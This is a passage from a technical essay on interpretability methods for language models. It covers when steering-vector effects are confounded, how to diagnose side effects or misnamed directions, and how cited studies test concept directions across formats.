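They assume that the network is smooth enough for the approximation in the first step, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the concept, and that steering has some effect. The argument also requires a single *n* that has no effect on any prompt, which may not exist because *J* changes from prompt to prompt. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 and found no direction that was disconnected from all later components.

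Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random directions orthogonal to each steering vector and scored the resulting texts with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible.

The output scores themselves were less alike. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's next-token scores about as much as steering did (40.9 versus 43.7 for formality). The experiment therefore shows that very different vectors can produce similar levels of a trait, but not that their outputs are indistinguishable.

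Their estimate of how many directions have no effect is also doubtful. They found that activations on 200 prompts varied along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 prompts cannot show variation along more than 200 dimensions, and a direction in which activations do not vary may still affect the output. In the small copying network, this method would classify *h₂* as having no effect, although it has twice the weight of *h₃*.

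Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest making the vector unique by requiring concepts to be independent, sparse or stable across different kinds of text, but they do not test these requirements. Observing more outputs would not help if *n* affects none of them. Data on how activations vary could help, such as the paired texts of Joshi and colleagues. Under their conditions, a concept's direction is determined by how activations move when the concept changes.

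In the copying network, changing the input moves the activations along (1, 0, 1). Patching along that line from *x = 5* gives (5, 0, 5), which is a state the network reaches on its own. The output is 5, which is correct. The direction includes *h₁*, which has no effect on the output, but it cannot include the dormant *h₂*, because *h₂* never varies.

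## Is it confounding? Three diagnoses and the tests that separate them

Suppose that a researcher steers a language model with a "politeness" direction, and the replies become longer as well as more polite. It is tempting to say that length confounds the effect of politeness. But a short argument seems to rule this out:

1. Overwriting an activation cuts every arrow into it, so nothing earlier in the network affects its value.
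2. A mediator–outcome confounder must have an arrow into the mediator.
3. Therefore, nothing can confound the effect of an intervention on a concept.

Both premises are true of activations. (Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it, so the arrows into it remain. But the researcher compares two runs of the same prompt, and everything upstream of the edit is the same in both.) However, the premises imply only that nothing confounds the effect of adding this vector at this layer, and the conclusion is about a concept. To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that adding the vector changes the concept and nothing else that affects the output.

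Experimenters who praise job seekers to make them confident need the same premise, that praise affects employment only through confidence.

### Three diagnoses

In the image-generation example from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, a direction learned from prompts about young women and old men changed gender along with age. There are three ways to describe what went wrong:

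- **Confounded training data.** Age and gender were correlated in the prompts that defined the direction.
- **A side effect of the edit.** Adding the vector changes gender as well as age.
- **A wrong name.** The vector represents the difference between a young woman and an old man, so it should not be called "age".

All three diagnoses are correct here, because the correlation caused the side effect and the side effect makes the name wrong. But each can occur without the others. Overlapping sparse autoencoder features cause side effects even if the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. A direction that works through a dormant pathway has the wrong name even if nobody compared labelled groups. If the output does not respond to gender, the confounded "age" direction still gives the right effect on that output.

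Only the first diagnosis is confounding in the usual sense. The confounding biases the direction before the researcher intervenes on anything, and it requires a different remedy from the other two problems.

| Diagnosis | Counterpart in studies of people | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded training data | A regression that leaves out a confounder | Balance the data, use minimal pairs or include the other property in the regression |
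| Side effect of the edit | Praise that also cheers people up | Choose an edit that leaves the other properties alone |
| Wrong name | A "confidence" questionnaire that measures optimism | Rename the direction or narrow the claim |

### Rebuilding the direction from different data

To test for confounded training data, the researcher can relearn the direction from data in which the concept and the suspected confounder have a different correlation. In the simple model with two properties, the steering effect is *a + bρ*, where *a* is the effect of the concept, *b* is the effect of the other property and ρ is their correlation in the training data. Two datasets with different values of ρ are enough to find *a* and *b*. If the effect is 0.64 when ρ is 0.6 and 0.19 when ρ is 0.1, then *b* is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and *a* is 0.1, so the other property contributed 0.54 of the original 0.64.

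The claim is in doubt if the effect differs more between datasets with different correlations than between two samples with the same correlation. The topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues is a test of this kind. Skewed data nearly halved the score of their basic direction but lowered the score of the direction from their own method by only 12%. Passing the test does not rule out confounding by a property whose correlation with the concept is the same in both datasets.

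Rebuilding the direction is sometimes impossible. Yuan and Vlachos could not balance right and wrong answers for a model that never recognised a contradiction. Of the 18 models they tested, 12 recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions, and only two recognised at least half.

In that case, the researcher can calculate how strong the correlation would have to be to explain the result. She estimates *b* by steering along a direction for the suspected confounder alone, then divides the original effect by *b*. If the "politeness" direction raises a score by 0.3 and a "length" direction raises it by 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 in the training data would account for the whole politeness effect. Imai and colleagues calculated the same kind of threshold for unmeasured confounders in studies of people. The calculation assumes that both properties move the activations equally far, which was not true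 of topic.

### Keeping the reading fixed and varying the edit

Many different edits can set a probe to the same reading, so a researcher has to choose one. To find out how much the choice matters, she can try several edits that change the reading by the same amount and report the range of effects.

In the linear case, this gives a sensitivity analysis. The probe's reading is *w · h* and the output is *v · h*, where *v = τw + r* and *r* is perpendicular to *w*. Any edit that raises the reading by 1 is the smallest such edit plus a change *n* that leaves the reading unchanged. The edit's effect on the output is *τ + r · n*. If the researcher allows *n* any length up to κ, the effect lies between *τ − κ‖r‖* and *τ + κ‖r‖*, where *‖r‖* is the length of *r*.

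In the earlier example, the probe read *h₁ + h₂* and the output was *3h₁ − h₂*, so *τ* is 1 and *r* is (2, −2). The smallest edit raises both activations by ½.

| Largest *n* allowed, relative to the smallest edit | Range of effects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| ½ | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 |

The sign of the effect is uncertain once *n* can be more than half as long as the smallest edit. In the sensitivity analysis for people, ρ has one true value, which nobody can observe. Here, the researcher can produce every effect in the range. She has to decide which edits count as changing the concept, and running more prompts will not narrow the range.

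A range that included zero for edits no larger than the differences between ordinary prompts would count against the claim. Those differences are a better guide to a reasonable κ than the length of the smallest edit, which depends on the units of the activations. The researcher can also use the differences as edits by taking pairs of prompts whose readings differ by 1 and adding the whole difference between their activations.

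Random choices of *n* make the effect look more stable than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change is almost at right angles to *r*, so it typically has about 1/64 of the effect of the most influential change of the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding random directions to a steering vector hardly changed how polite or formal the text was. That result would be likely even if a few directions had large effects, so a researcher should also use the gradient to search for the *n* with the largest effect.

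A researcher reporting an edit in a linear system needs to give only the average change in each activation. Tsao and colleagues show, in an example with normally distributed components, that random variation around these averages does not change the average effect. Tossing a coin to decide whether to raise *h₁* or *h₂* by 1 has the same average effect as raising both by ½.

### Holding other concepts fixed

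To test for a side effect, the researcher looks for an edit that changes the reading for the concept but not the reading for another property. In the earlier example of steering with *u + 0.6v*, removing the change along *v* reduces the effect from 0.6 to zero, so the concept did not cause it.

This test depends on a good probe for the other property, learned from data in which the two properties vary separately. She should hold that other property fixed only at the layer she edits. If changing politeness there leads to a longer reply through its effect on later layers, the extra length is part of the effect of politeness.

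She also needs to look for side effects where they could appear. Yuan and Vlachos point out that the usual checks use unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions. Such checks would not reveal that a steering vector pushes a model towards the word "contradiction", because that is never the answer to a trivia question. Their test uses problems that have the same possible answers as the target task and that the model already solves at least 95% of the time.

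### Interventional indirect effects

Epidemiologists have a formal way to switch one mediator while holding others at their old values. The **interventional indirect effect** replaces a person's mediator with a random draw from the values of similar people under a given treatment. In the job-seeker example, each workshop attendee would get a confidence level drawn from similar people who did not attend, instead of the level that attendee would have had without the workshop.

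This change makes the effect easier to identify because it no longer requires cross-world independence, but it also defines a different effect. In the made-up population whose attendees find work only at their no-workshop level of confidence, the natural indirect effect was −50 percentage points. With random draws, half of the attendees find work whichever group the draws come from, so the interventional effect is zero.

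Vansteelandt and Daniel extended the idea to several mediators in 2017. If the treatment changes from *a* to *a\**, the effect through mediator *j* is:

*E[Y(a\*, Mⱼ(a\*), M₋ⱼ(a)) − Y(a\*, Mⱼ(a), M₋ⱼ(a))]*

Here *M₋ⱼ* stands for all the other mediators, and each *M* is a random draw. Only mediator *j* differs between the two terms. The researcher does not need to know which mediators cause which, but the separate effects may not add up to the total indirect effect. A residual term accounts for the part due to how the mediators vary together.

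A researcher doesn't need random draws for a neuron because she can compute its value under either prompt. Random draws are useful for a concept when no second prompt exists. If an autopilot is climbing, she can't observe what its "dive" activations would have been in the same situation, but she can draw them from similar situations in which it dived.

### Training a network to respond to its concepts

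Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use interventional indirect effects to train a network. They keep most of an existing network and replace its final part with a "wrapper". The wrapper converts the network's activations into one vector per concept and computes the output from these vectors alone. The length of a vector shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can record how. Training then penalises the wrapper in three main cases:

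- The output changes when a random draw replaces the vector of an absent concept.
- The separate contributions of the concepts that are present do not add up to the correct output.
- The contributions of all the concepts do not add up to the wrapper's own output.

To evaluate the wrapper, they compare similar inputs whose labels differ by one swap, such as "dive" for "climb". They switch the concept vectors from one set of inputs to the other, one group at a time, and record how far the output moves at each step. They then report the share of this movement that comes from concepts that are present. For bird photographs, they instead set each concept to absent in turn and do not use the causal training.

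| Task | Wrapper with causal training | Wrapper without it | Earlier concept-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying behind another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a car round a track | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

In the two control tasks, the earlier model identified the concepts with at least 90% accuracy, but it did no better than if the effect were spread evenly over all of them. This is good evidence that a model can identify concepts accurately without its output depending on the right ones. Most of the improvement came from the wrapper's design rather than the causal training. In the bird task, some of the improvement is automatic, because training already pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero and the test only sets them to zero.

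In the aircraft example, two concepts are present at any time, one for the type of pursuit and one for climbing or diving. The 94.5% is the share for "climb", and it comes only from comparisons in which the type of pursuit changes and the aircraft climbs in both sets. It is therefore not the share of the effect that passes through the concept that changed. Some of it may be a side effect, although the "climb" vector may legitimately differ between the sets if the aircraft climbs in a different way.

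Rountree and colleagues prove that nothing confounds the concept vectors and the output, because the input can affect the output only through those vectors. Like the argument about cutting arrows, this proof doesn't show that the vectors are named correctly. If red birds in the training photographs usually had crests, and the "red plumage" vector carried information about crests, the proof would still hold but the name would be wrong. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to effects inside the wrapper.

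The method also relies heavily on its labels. In a version of the model used for testing variations, making 10% of the aircraft labels wrong reduced the share carried by the concepts present from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy at identifying the concepts stayed at about 96%. The share probably fell because the causal training uses the labels to decide which concepts may affect the output, so wrong labels penalise the right behaviour.

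### Trying the direction in another format

If a direction represents a concept, it should still do so when the language or format of the text changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. Their prompts gave a few examples of a relation and asked the model to continue the pattern. They wrote prompts for each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

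Researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads in four Llama and Qwen models. For **function vectors**, they chose heads by activation patching. They scrambled the examples in a prompt (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?), replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer, "dirty", rose. For **concept vectors**, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. The top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap in any model.

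Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. To see whether this mattered for steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. In one example, the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

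| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The "su" is presumably the start of *sucré*, a French word for sweet, and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with a bracket. This is a single example, but the pattern was similar across relations and models. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the format matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In another experiment, concept vectors from English antonyms steered the model towards Spanish antonyms when the prompt was in Spanish.

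A researcher who tested only the English open-ended format would have concluded that the function vector represented "antonym", though a more accurate label would include the format. Patching from one format into another would not have revealed the mistake, because it still picked out the heads used for function vectors and never those used for concept vectors. A component can therefore have a causal effect in every format even though the vector it supplies differs between formats.

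Failing this test does not show which diagnosis is correct. These vectors are averages, not differences between groups, so they include whatever the prompts in one format have in common. In the multiple-choice data, the relation never appears without the multiple-choice format, so this is a case of both confounded training data and a wrong name. Subtracting the average over all seven relations in the same format would show how much of the mismatch remains.

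Passing the test does not prove that the network relies on the direction either. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen an existing pattern, while function vectors can introduce one.

### Stating what the evidence identifies

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state three things when they make a claim about a network's internals:

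- The **estimand** is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly.
- The **intervention class** is the set of manipulations that the claim is about.
- The **equivalence class** is the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a steering vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests or reply politely. The experiment identifies how the outputs change as the researcher adds more of the vector. Researchers usually make the stronger claim that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses for the concept. Joshi and colleagues object that the vector may mix several concepts, may be one of many that work, or may work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. To support the stronger claim, they ask for evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text, affects only a limited part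 of the network's activity and combines predictably with other interventions.

A claim about the politeness direction might then read: "Adding twice this vector after layer 12 raises the rated politeness of replies to customer complaints by 0.3 points. The evidence does not distinguish politeness from length." Another researcher could check this more easily than "we found the politeness direction".

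Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

They also treat activation patching as insufficient evidence for counterfactual claims about a single prompt. This seems too strict for raw units, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt and compute what the output would have been. For concepts, the harder problem is the equivalence class, because she can know exactly how an edit changed the output for a prompt and still not know which concept the edit changed.

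### When reliable control is enough

A practical researcher may respond that a vector is useful if it reliably makes replies polite, whatever it represents. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging methods by their results on well-chosen test tasks instead of by internal measurements.

This is reasonable when the researcher cares only about the output, can check it, and will use the vector on inputs like those she tested. If polite replies are also longer, she can notice and decide whether that matters. For this purpose, the function vectors are the better tool despite their mixed content, as long as the format stays the same.

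The purpose also determines how precisely she must identify a direction. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier can work with a mixture of concepts if a straight boundary still separates the two groups. Steering may need only the right subspace, a set of directions that together carry the concept. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions.

Being able to control a model's behavior is not enough to explain it, or to show that a concept plays no part in it. Suppose a researcher deletes a "deception" direction, sees no change and concludes that the model was not being deceptive. If the direction represents something else, the experiment provides no evidence about deception.

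New kinds of input are a further difficulty. In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. In an extreme example from Yuan and Vlachos, all four models scored 100% when steering was applied only to the types of problem that the models had been failing. But the correct answer to every problem of those types was "contradiction", so anyone who knew when to apply the steering already knew the answer.
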